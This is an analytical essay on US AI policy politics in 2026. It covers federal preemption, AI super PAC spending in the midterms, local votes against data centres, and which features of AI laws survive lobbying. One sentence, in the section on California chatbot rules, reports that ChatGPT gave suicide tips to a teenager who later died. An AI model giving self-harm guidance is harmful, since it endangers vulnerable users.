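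People who worry about catastrophe have their own reasons to want a federal law. The harm from an AI-assisted biological attack would cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence about weapons that state attorneys general cannot see. It could also suspend a model nationwide. They might reasonably give up three state disclosure laws for one strong federal regulator. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

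This is a good argument for replacing state laws with a federal law that is at least as strong, but a weak one for the 2025 moratorium, which would have left a gap while Congress decided what to do. The patchwork is also less of a problem for frontier safety than one would expect from the totals, because most state AI laws cover other subjects and the three safety laws share much of their text.

The harder disagreement is over what happens when a federal law goes out of date. Carson objected that the June draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a "federal ceiling". States have passed AI laws faster than Congress, so a ceiling could leave nobody able to respond to a new danger. But a floor would let stricter state laws multiply again, and a company would still have to follow all of them.

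### Whether the opponents could agree on a law

"It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, after the moratorium's defeat. The opponents could keep preemption out of a bill without settling their differences, which a federal law would force them to do. Tennessee could go on protecting musicians, California could regulate frontier developers, and a state that wanted neither law could do nothing.

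Some of their wishes conflict. Davis's grievances include AI companies that "cancel conservatives", a complaint few Democrats would want a safety law to address. Governors want to keep their powers. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's online safety and privacy, so she seems to object less to preemption itself than to preemption without those protections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, took a similar position on the June draft. He praised its attention to catastrophic risk and said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

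Trahan's floor is probably the version they could most easily all support, since none of them would lose a stronger state law. But it wouldn't give industry the uniform rules it wants from a federal bill, and it might remove Obernolte's reason for sponsoring one. Even with Democrats in control of both chambers, it would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. It would also need the signature of Trump, who still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

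## What the 2026 US elections showed about AI as a voting issue

Lawmakers pay attention to calls, letters and hostile advertisements partly because they fear losing their seats. On AI, they mostly had to guess at that risk until 2026, when super PACs devoted to the issue spent heavily on congressional races. The spending ran from the primaries, where each party chose its candidates, to the midterm elections on 3 November. Lawmakers could then see whether the industry's money could end a career, and whether voters would punish anyone over AI.

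### Four networks and their money

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

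In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Before the election, the newsletter Citation Needed counted $75.8 million across the network's three super PACs. Some of the difference is probably money in the network's non-profit offshoot, Build American AI.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and also has one arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company ruled out using its gifts on elections. Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers gave directly to the super PACs. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a gift that covers a group's policy work frees other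 donors' money for campaigns.

Two more groups focused on attacking candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which raises money from AI-industry employees and from teachers' and professors' unions, wants to make the industry's donations "politically toxic". Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead the second group, Tomorrow Together. According to Gage, the two groups' backers include Democratic party donors.

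By 6 November, AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the elections, $27.9 million of it from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the other three networks and their allies. The industry's opponents therefore outspent it by about 60%, although Leading the Future had advertised a much larger war chest. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Gage took the spending figures from a tracker that pulls in federal filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Stan cites a rival tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats, which may include different committees.

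### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future picked Alex Bores as its most prominent target because he had written New York's RAISE Act, which he sponsored in the Assembly. He was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". The industry was signalling that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without its input, while Public First was signalling that it would help them.

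Reports of the spending differ because they count different groups.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | | The same two networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All safety-minded AI super PACs, and Leading the Future |

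Subtracting $8.1 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, a little under Stan's figure. Rogelberg's figure is higher, probably because it includes Public First's allies. One ally was Dream NYC, whose donors worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote to about 35% for Bores, even though AI money had favoured Bores by roughly two to one. Lasher was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Together, Bloomberg's contribution and Leading the Future's spending against Bores came to about $18 million, close to the highest estimate of what AI groups spent for Bores. Because both sides were well funded, the race can't show what happens when an AI network attacks a candidate who has no wealthy backers.

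Leading the Future could point to the defeat of the RAISE Act's sponsor, but Public First could reply that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation. On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Kovacevich thought both sides had fallen short, because the industry hadn't kept a supporter of regulation out of Congress and Public First couldn't claim to have elected a champion.

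The elections offer a mixed lesson for legislators considering whether to sponsor a safety bill. Opponents spent $8 million attacking Bores, but supporters spent more defending him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support. The attack on Bores may have had more influence before anyone voted, if Leading the Future's first advertisement against him did scare Governor Hochul during the RAISE Act negotiations.

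### The industry retreated to safe seats

The two largest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. They were much more careful afterwards. A few days before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to Stan, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

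A super PAC can build an impressive record by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future had used its money similarly in some early primaries. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that its Republican arm spent $747,550 on one candidate and $511,025 on another, both of whom won easily enough to avoid a run-off.

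Money spent this way may still be useful, because a member of Congress may be grateful for it and take a meeting, much as congressional offices did for donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. But it doesn't show other politicians that the network can end their careers.

Leading the Future did badly in more competitive races. The table lists the main general-election results Gage reports, excluding the industry's safe seats.

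| Network | Got the result it wanted | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans, lost |
| Public First | Democrats Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won, as did Republican senator Pete Ricketts | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |
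| Guardrails Alliance (attacks) | Republicans Jon Husted, Flint, Buckhout and Jay Feely lost, as did Democrat Jimmy Gomez | None |
| Tomorrow Together (attacks) | Husted and five other Republicans lost | None |

The industry made its largest bet in South Carolina, where press reports put its spending on Graham at $4.8 million and federal filings showed $3.2 million by 6 November. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. If the $4.8 million figure is right, nearly half of that total went to this one race, so the retreat is clearer in the number of races than in the amount spent.

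### What the Democratic wave explains

Democrats won almost everywhere in the 2026 midterms. They took both chambers of Congress and flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Anyone who attacked Republicans that year was therefore going to look effective, whether or not the attacks changed the results.

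Party predicts the results in the first two rows of the table much better than AI policy does. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Republicans backed by Public First did almost as badly as those backed by Leading the Future, the industry network, winning one race out of five compared with none out of three. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate, the Democrat, won.

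Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have a combined record of 11 wins out of 11, but both counted Husted's defeat, so the total covers ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any AI advertising. If the races were independent, all nine would lose 13% of the time. The real chance would be higher because a Democratic wave would affect every race at once. Gomez's defeat is more informative because a Democratic wave can't explain why a Democrat lost, but one race is too few to credit the advertisements.

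More groups claim credit for Husted's defeat in Ohio than for any other result. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the winner, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers". Two AI networks also attacked Husted. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to save him, which White calls the most expensive loss of the midterms. Any of the attacks may have helped Brown, but Republicans also lost Senate races in states as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina. To isolate the effect of AI money, a researcher would need to test whether the candidates the networks attacked lost more ground than similar Republicans they ignored.

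The industry's defeats still give politicians less reason to believe that opposing it will end their careers, since spending millions didn't protect its candidates from the Democratic wave. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less. They might reasonably stay cautious, though, because Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028, when there may be no wave to protect the candidates it opposes.

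### Few people voted on AI alone

A politician also has to guess how many voters cared about AI. In the last weeks of the campaign, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gathered polls in which hardly anyone ranked AI as their top issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar finding after the election from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. An exit poll seems to contradict these findings.

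| Poll | What it asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue for your vote | Under 0.5% said AI or data centres | Hashim and colleagues |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI | Hashim and colleagues |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI | Mills |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor | Gage |

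In the first three polls, people had to pick one issue. In the exit poll, voters could call AI a major factor without ranking it above other issues, and a generally unhappy voter can call many things major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but American broadcasters usually share exit polls, so this is probably the same finding.

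CBS News also reported that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Their party usually mattered more to their vote than data centres did, whatever they told the pollster about major factors.

A small number of voters can still decide a close race. If 1% of voters chose on AI alone, and a quarter of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, the margin would move by half a percentage point, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. That would matter in a handful of seats. Brad Carson of Public First similarly argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which have rarely been top-five issues but can swing elections.

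Campaigns behaved as though AI moved votes. According to Hashim and colleagues, technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics Democrats spent advertising money on, and one advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Most of this advertising seems to have been about electricity bills, jobs and corruption, and a candidate can win votes on those issues without mentioning frontier models.

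Some officials changed their policies before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had boasted in 2025 that his state would be a global centre for Google's AI data centres. PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that he paused their construction shortly before the election. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a ploy and beat him. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also turned against "irresponsible" data centres, and won another term. We can't tell from these two results whether changing course helped, since both matched the national swing to the Democrats. But both governors evidently took voters' anger seriously enough to act on it.

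### Data centres lost 40 of 41 local votes

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals to support construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have applied to other kinds of development.

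Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua, Urbana and several other towns banned data centres outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts. In Florida, Edgewater wrote a ban into its city charter.

Opponents tend to put measures on the ballot where they already expect to win, which makes any list of their victories look better than it should. This selection can't easily explain the results on the 13 proposals in favour of construction, although opponents may have forced some of those votes too. Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. The Democratic wave therefore explains these results poorly, though it explains most of the candidate races.

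Money doesn't explain these results well either. The industry lost all 21 votes in Ohio, one of the first targets of Build American AI's data-centre campaign, though it is unclear how much of the group's money reached those towns. The foreign donors whom some critics blame for the opposition would have had to manufacture it in dozens of small towns at once.

The available evidence suggests the organising was ordinary local politics. In Festus, Missouri, a city of about 12,000, residents were fighting a $6 billion data centre before the August primary. They drove neighbours to the polls and stood outside polling places to spread the word, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. The winner of a Republican county primary had criticised how officials communicated about the project, while the losing candidates had taken no public position on it.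 The organising was decentralised, but it relied more on residents' cars and free time than on social media, which also made it a costly signal in Tufekci's terms.

### Why a town vote is unlike an AI safety law

Data centres could lose ballot measures nearly everywhere even though only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, because a ballot measure covers one issue. Voters can oppose a data centre and still vote for whichever party they like, whereas in choosing between candidates they have to weigh AI against food prices, abortion and party loyalty. In Kollman's terms, a ballot measure only has to be popular with the people who turn out, while a candidate's position on AI has to be salient to lose her votes.

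The drawbacks of data centres were also easy to see, unlike the bioweapon attacks that frontier developers' safety plans are supposed to prevent. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. In an earlier poll, described in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026), the most important factor was whether people thought a large data centre would make their community a better or worse place to live. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a Texas organiser says that rural counties resented subsidies for data centres because officials were closing their schools for lack of money.

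Free-riding is also less of a problem for campaigns against data centres. A town that keeps one out keeps its quiet and farmland, and its residents can still use chatbots that run elsewhere, whereas the benefits of a law that prevented an AI catastrophe would be spread over the whole world.

These voters could also decide directly, without needing the approval of a committee chair or governor. Towns in California couldn't restrict a frontier developer this way, because SB 53 overrides new local rules. A ban on a local data centre is also much easier to draft than a safety law.

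Some of the anger at data centres might still carry over into support for AI safety laws. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a proxy for wider arguments about billionaires and inequality. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. Those voters would probably like the idea of a law restraining AI developers, but they could want a crackdown without supporting outside audits or a 72-hour reporting deadline. A lawmaker who voted for a data-centre moratorium and against both of those requirements could truthfully tell them she had stood up to the AI industry.

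## Which features of an AI law invite pressure or withstand it

Campaigns over an AI law continue after a governor signs it. The state still has to put the law into effect, which can mean writing rules, hiring staff and waiting for a start date. It then has to keep the law in place while companies sue and newly elected legislators reconsider it. A clause that helps a law at one stage can hurt it at another. For example, a late start date makes a bill easier to pass because it gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives them time to push for repeal.

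The public mostly stops paying attention after an AI law is signed, while companies still have staff whose job is to follow the rules and, if possible, get them changed in the company's favour. This difference matters more if the law depends on the public to keep watching.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise government agencies. They distinguished two methods. In a "police patrol", officials go looking for violations, usually by inspecting a sample of what an agency does. With a "fire alarm", lawmakers give outsiders the information and legal rights to spot violations and complain, and step in only after a complaint. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer fire alarms, because officials on patrol spend much of their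 time on things that turn out to be fine, and a legislator gets more thanks for answering a voter's complaint than for finding a problem nobody had noticed.

The distinction also applies to states supervising AI companies. SB 53 relies mostly on fire alarms, leaving whistleblowers and watchdogs such as the Midas Project to notice when a company ignores its published safety plan. Illinois has added a patrol by requiring annual audits of the largest developers from 2028, whether or not anyone has complained.

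SB 53's warning mechanisms depend on public attention. Somebody has to read a company's long technical plan, notice that the company isn't following it, and persuade the Attorney General, the only one who can sue. If watchdog groups run out of money and reporters lose interest, the plans will stay online without anyone checking them. Whistleblower protection has the same weakness, since an engineer has less reason to risk her career if she expects nobody to act on her report.

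SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Bad publicity probably deters companies that size more than the fine does, but only if people are paying attention.

McCubbins and Schwartz's argument for "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from citizens and interest groups, is weaker for AI safety laws than for most regulation. This kind of oversight works best when a harm already has victims, and a developer that skips a test for bioweapon risks creates no victims who could complain. Employees may be the only people close enough to report it in time.

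### Why some reforms last

Patrols cost money, and a later legislature can stop funding them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked why some American reforms last while others fall apart once the publicity fades. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes, but Congress opened new ones in the following years because its members still had the same reasons to do favours for constituents and donors. Airline deregulation, by contrast, lasted. The agency that had controlled fares and routes closed, new airlines started up, and existing ones rebuilt their networks around the new rules. Reversing the reform would then have cost many companies money.

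Patashnik concluded that a reform is more likely to last if it changes who has power or leads people to make investments they will want to protect, and that its popularity when it is signed matters much less.

By that test, a disclosure law is fragile, because publishing a safety plan takes little investment and few people would be worse off if the duty were repealed. Mandatory audits may be more durable. Auditing firms will hire specialists and earn fees because of the Illinois law, so they will have a reason to lobby against repeal. Developers that have paid to comply may also want their competitors to keep paying. But this is a prediction, since the audits haven't started.

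### Who thinks the law is aimed at them

A clear threshold reassures people who fall below it. Anyone can tell without a lawyer whether they have $500 million in revenue. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is harder to understand, but a laptop performing ten trillion operations a second would take about 300,000 years to reach it.

Rules on modified models can undo that reassurance. If a law might cover people who adapt a large model, or hold the model's original developer responsible for what they do, everyone who downloads models has a reason to worry. SB 1047's fine-tuning clauses had this effect. Opponents only had to show that a student couldn't easily rule out being covered. SB 53 was clearer about whom it covered and avoided a similar revolt, but it also dropped the shutdown duty, so we can't tell how much the clarity helped.

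Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination, attracted a different kind of opponent. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions such as hiring and lending, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Its duties applied to both the companies that built these systems and the businesses that used them. Employers and banks already have trade associations, so they didn't need an online campaign to organise.

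Narrow coverage also has drawbacks. It removes thousands of potential opponents but leaves the few companies that can best afford lobbyists. The thresholds also go out of date. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In six years the same run would cost $12.5 million. A law with a compute threshold would then reach much smaller companies, while a law with a $100 million cost threshold would no longer cover that model.

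### Duties that frighten people and duties that need watching

Liability and shutdown duties are easier to attack than disclosure duties while a bill is before the legislature. But once a law is in force, liability depends less on public attention, because people who have been harmed have their own reason to sue. The duties that are easiest to pass, such as disclosure, therefore tend to need the most help from campaigners later.

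Letting people sue under a law means enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator, but it can also increase business opposition. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case, with no regulator involved. The cost of these cases gave businesses a strong reason to lobby against the law, and in 2024 the legislature reduced the damages that people could claim.

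Most AI safety laws avoid that fight by leaving enforcement to an attorney general. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to make clear that private citizens couldn't sue under it, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. This gives companies less to fear, but it also lets an attorney general who has other priorities, or who doesn't want to take on a big employer, effectively veto the law after passage by not enforcing it.

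### Mandatory audits in Illinois and voluntary ones in California

A law that requires audits depends less on one official's interest, because someone has to examine the company every year. Legislators in California have found audit requirements hard to pass. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of the state's later audit bill, lists four bills from 2025 that began with an audit requirement and then lost it: SB 53, a bill on biased AI in health care, and two bills on companion chatbots.

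The committee's staff found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups, which argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession, with no agreed standards and no way to discipline a bad auditor. Staff concluded that the main obstacle was this missing framework, not a lack of interest in audits.

A trade group that dislikes audits can say it would accept them once a proper profession exists, and then oppose a bill that would help create one. The Chamber opposed SB 813 unless the legislature amended it, but it reasonably objected that the bill would have seven commissioners oversee safety standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport.

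SB 813 became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. Under an early version, certification might have helped protect developers in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By June 2026, the bill would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. A state agency has until 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as independent verifiers, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

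The Senate passed the earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final one by 37 to 0. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and its companion, AB 1405, which will require auditors to register with the state by 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still opposed both because it didn't want California to have its own auditing regime. Few other companies had much reason to fight the scheme, because they could ignore it.

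Even a voluntary scheme could make a later law easier to pass. If SB 813 produces a group of qualified auditors, opponents will no longer be able to argue that none exist, and the auditors will want more customers. But if developers don't hire them, the profession may never form. Elsewhere, Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers and that Virginia has asked a commission whether verifiers would be useful.

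In Illinois, by contrast, the largest developers can't opt out. According to the California committee's staff, each audit report must include any material departures from the law, an assessment of the company's internal controls and the auditor's conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, and the company must publish a summary. Rewind 93.5 reports that large developers will also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so the agency depends less on the legislature's yearly budget.

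Companies also influenced this scheme. After Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the safety group Secure AI raised concerns, legislators clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect trade secrets, but they kept the audits compulsory.

Auditors face a less public kind of pressure, from the companies that pay them. SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier that wants next year's contract still has a reason to assess the company favourably. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out. They point to the voluntary arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, under which independent evaluators would work inside the companies. By November, disagreements had started over what the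 evaluators could publish.

### Changing the thresholds

The numerical thresholds in an AI law need updating, and the power to update them attracts lobbying. Under California's SB 53, a state department reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, but the legislature has to pass them. In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

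If legislators have to update a threshold themselves, each change must get through the committees and the governor again, so a company that benefits from an outdated threshold only has to block a bill. An agency can move faster, but American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, which gives mass campaigns another target.

The number of comments on a proposed rule shouldn't decide the result. A court reviewing the rule asks whether the agency dealt with serious objections, and one detailed letter can raise an objection just as effectively as ten thousand copies of that letter. The huge number of comments on net neutrality, for instance, probably didn't change the outcome.

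Mass comments could still slow an agency down, especially if a language model has worded each one differently. Reading 100,000 such comments at two minutes each would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A company that prefers the old threshold would benefit from the delay even if the comments persuaded nobody. Agencies can also use AI to sort the comments, so this advantage may not last.

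The Chamber of Commerce complained that, under SB 813, the commission might set standards without public notice, comments or court review. The committee's staff thought this reasonable enough to suggest using the normal procedure. The final law instead directs the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Form letters can't overwhelm a working group, but a large company can spare engineers for meetings more easily than a three-person non-profit can.

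### How Colorado's law disappeared before it started

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, with a start date of February 2026. *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) reports that he had reservations from the beginning and asked legislators to revise the act in their 2025 session. They couldn't agree on how, and in a special session that August they only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. A working group of legislators, state officials and others then tried to reach an agreement.

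The extra months also gave opponents time to go to court. LawFuel reports that xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law was too vague, forced companies to express certain views and regulated businesses outside Colorado. The US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court stayed enforcement that month, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). The case was still pending when Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the original would have taken effect.

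Colorado's new law removed the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It still requires telling people about automated decisions and keeping records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must write rules for it, which was optional under the old law, and this rulemaking gives businesses another chance to influence the details.

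Each legislative session before a law takes effect gives opponents another chance to weaken it, even if earlier attempts failed, so supporters have to keep defending it. If a law had a 70% chance of surviving each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 34% chance of surviving three.

The delay also meant that nobody had benefited from the Colorado law and, in Patashnik's terms, there was hardly any investment to protect. No rejected job applicant had used it to correct a mistake, and few companies would have built a compliance system they wanted their rivals to match.

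A governor who disliked the law from the beginning would have been a problem under any timetable, so the start date doesn't explain everything. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also links the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's delay of its own rules. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had "broad bipartisan support", which suggests many legislators thought the original needed fixing. An earlier start might have given them a record of the law's actual problems and benefits to use.

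Illinois will provide another test. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill's first floor amendment appeared on 11 May 2026 and that both houses had passed it by 27 May. Opponents had only 16 days to react to the bill in that form. But the bill's audits don't start until January 2028, so opponents have the whole 2027 session to try to remove them.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, exposes a law even more, because opponents only have to block the renewal. Such a clause can also help reformers. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, the day after the surveillance powers it limited expired. The federal AI draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for only three years, after which industry would have had to win the override again.

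### The California children's ballot measure

A ballot initiative avoids most of the stages where a bill can be blocked. In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, and the governor can't veto the result. The legislature can't amend it without another public vote unless the initiative allows it to. An initiative is therefore an obvious next step for campaigners whose bill the governor has just vetoed.

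In October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). A week after the veto, the group filed a ballot initiative that reused much of the bill's wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

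OpenAI then filed its own initiative, which CalMatters reports was close to existing law. If voters approved both, the one with more votes would take effect. OpenAI could therefore defeat the rival initiative by making its own milder proposal more popular, without persuading anyone to vote against protecting children. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into one measure.

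Sponsors still faced long odds. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) report in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy* that 19% of the initiatives filed since 1911 had reached the ballot and that voters had approved 35% of those, so about 7% of all filings became law. Sponsors needed 546,651 signatures within six months, which favours campaigns that can pay people to collect them. Direct democracy is therefore less independent of organised money than it sounds.

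The merged measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (California Office of the Attorney General, 2026), would have given the Attorney General exclusive power to enforce its new safety duties. Fines would have been $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful ones. The measure would have required yearly independent audits but kept the full reports confidential. Individual families could still have sued for actual harm under other laws, but the text didn't give class actions the same protection.

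Changing any of this would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses and the governor's signature, and the changes would have had to further the measure's purposes. These requirements would have stopped a future legislature from quietly weakening the rules after a lobbying campaign, but they would also have kept a simple majority from strengthening them if chatbots harmed children in ways the drafters hadn't expected.

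Some child-safety groups objected that the measure would shield the companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In March 2026 a coalition urged OpenAI to withdraw it completely. EPIC (2026), which signed the coalition's letter, argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and "cement" protections that were too narrow.

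California's new rules came from the legislature instead. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, a chatbot law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. It imposes time limits for minors, whereas the ballot measure would have given parents tools to set them. The law also requires chatbot companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, and companies that fail to act could be liable.

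The initiative may have helped produce this result by giving both sides a reason to bargain. Klaus and colleagues point out that sponsors can withdraw an initiative before the election, which leaves room for a deal with legislators. California's 2018 consumer privacy law came from such a deal, in which the sponsor of an initiative withdrew it in return for the bill. But legislators had already passed AB 1064 in 2025 without such a threat, and more families had sued OpenAI by the time Newsom signed SB 1119. Nobody has shown that he would have vetoed the new bill without the ballot campaign.

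### How strong the evidence is for each feature

Most of the evidence comes from one or two laws, and legislators usually changed several features at once. The table rates how well the examples support the mechanism.

| Feature | Whom it mobilises | When it is most exposed | Example | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rules on modified models | Open-source developers and start-ups | Before passage | SB 1047 | Moderate: developers complained about these clauses, but also about others |
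| Duties on businesses that use AI | Employers and trade groups | Between signing and start date | Colorado AI Act | Weak: the governor also disliked the law |
| Private lawsuits | Injured people in favour, companies against | Before passage and after large payouts | Illinois biometric law | Moderate: many cases, but from another field |
| Disclosure and whistleblower rules | Few opponents; watchdogs once in force | After passage, when attention fades | SB 53 | Weak: the law is less than a year old |
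| Mandatory audits | Trade groups against; perhaps auditors in favour later | Before passage and before the first audit | Dropped from four California bills, kept in Illinois | Moderate on passage; none yet on survival |
| Late start date | Opponents who lost the first vote | Every session before it starts | Colorado AI Act | Moderate: a clear sequence in one state |
| Agency control of thresholds | Companies near the threshold and mass commenters | Whenever the agency proposes a change | Net neutrality comments | Weak: no test yet on an AI threshold |
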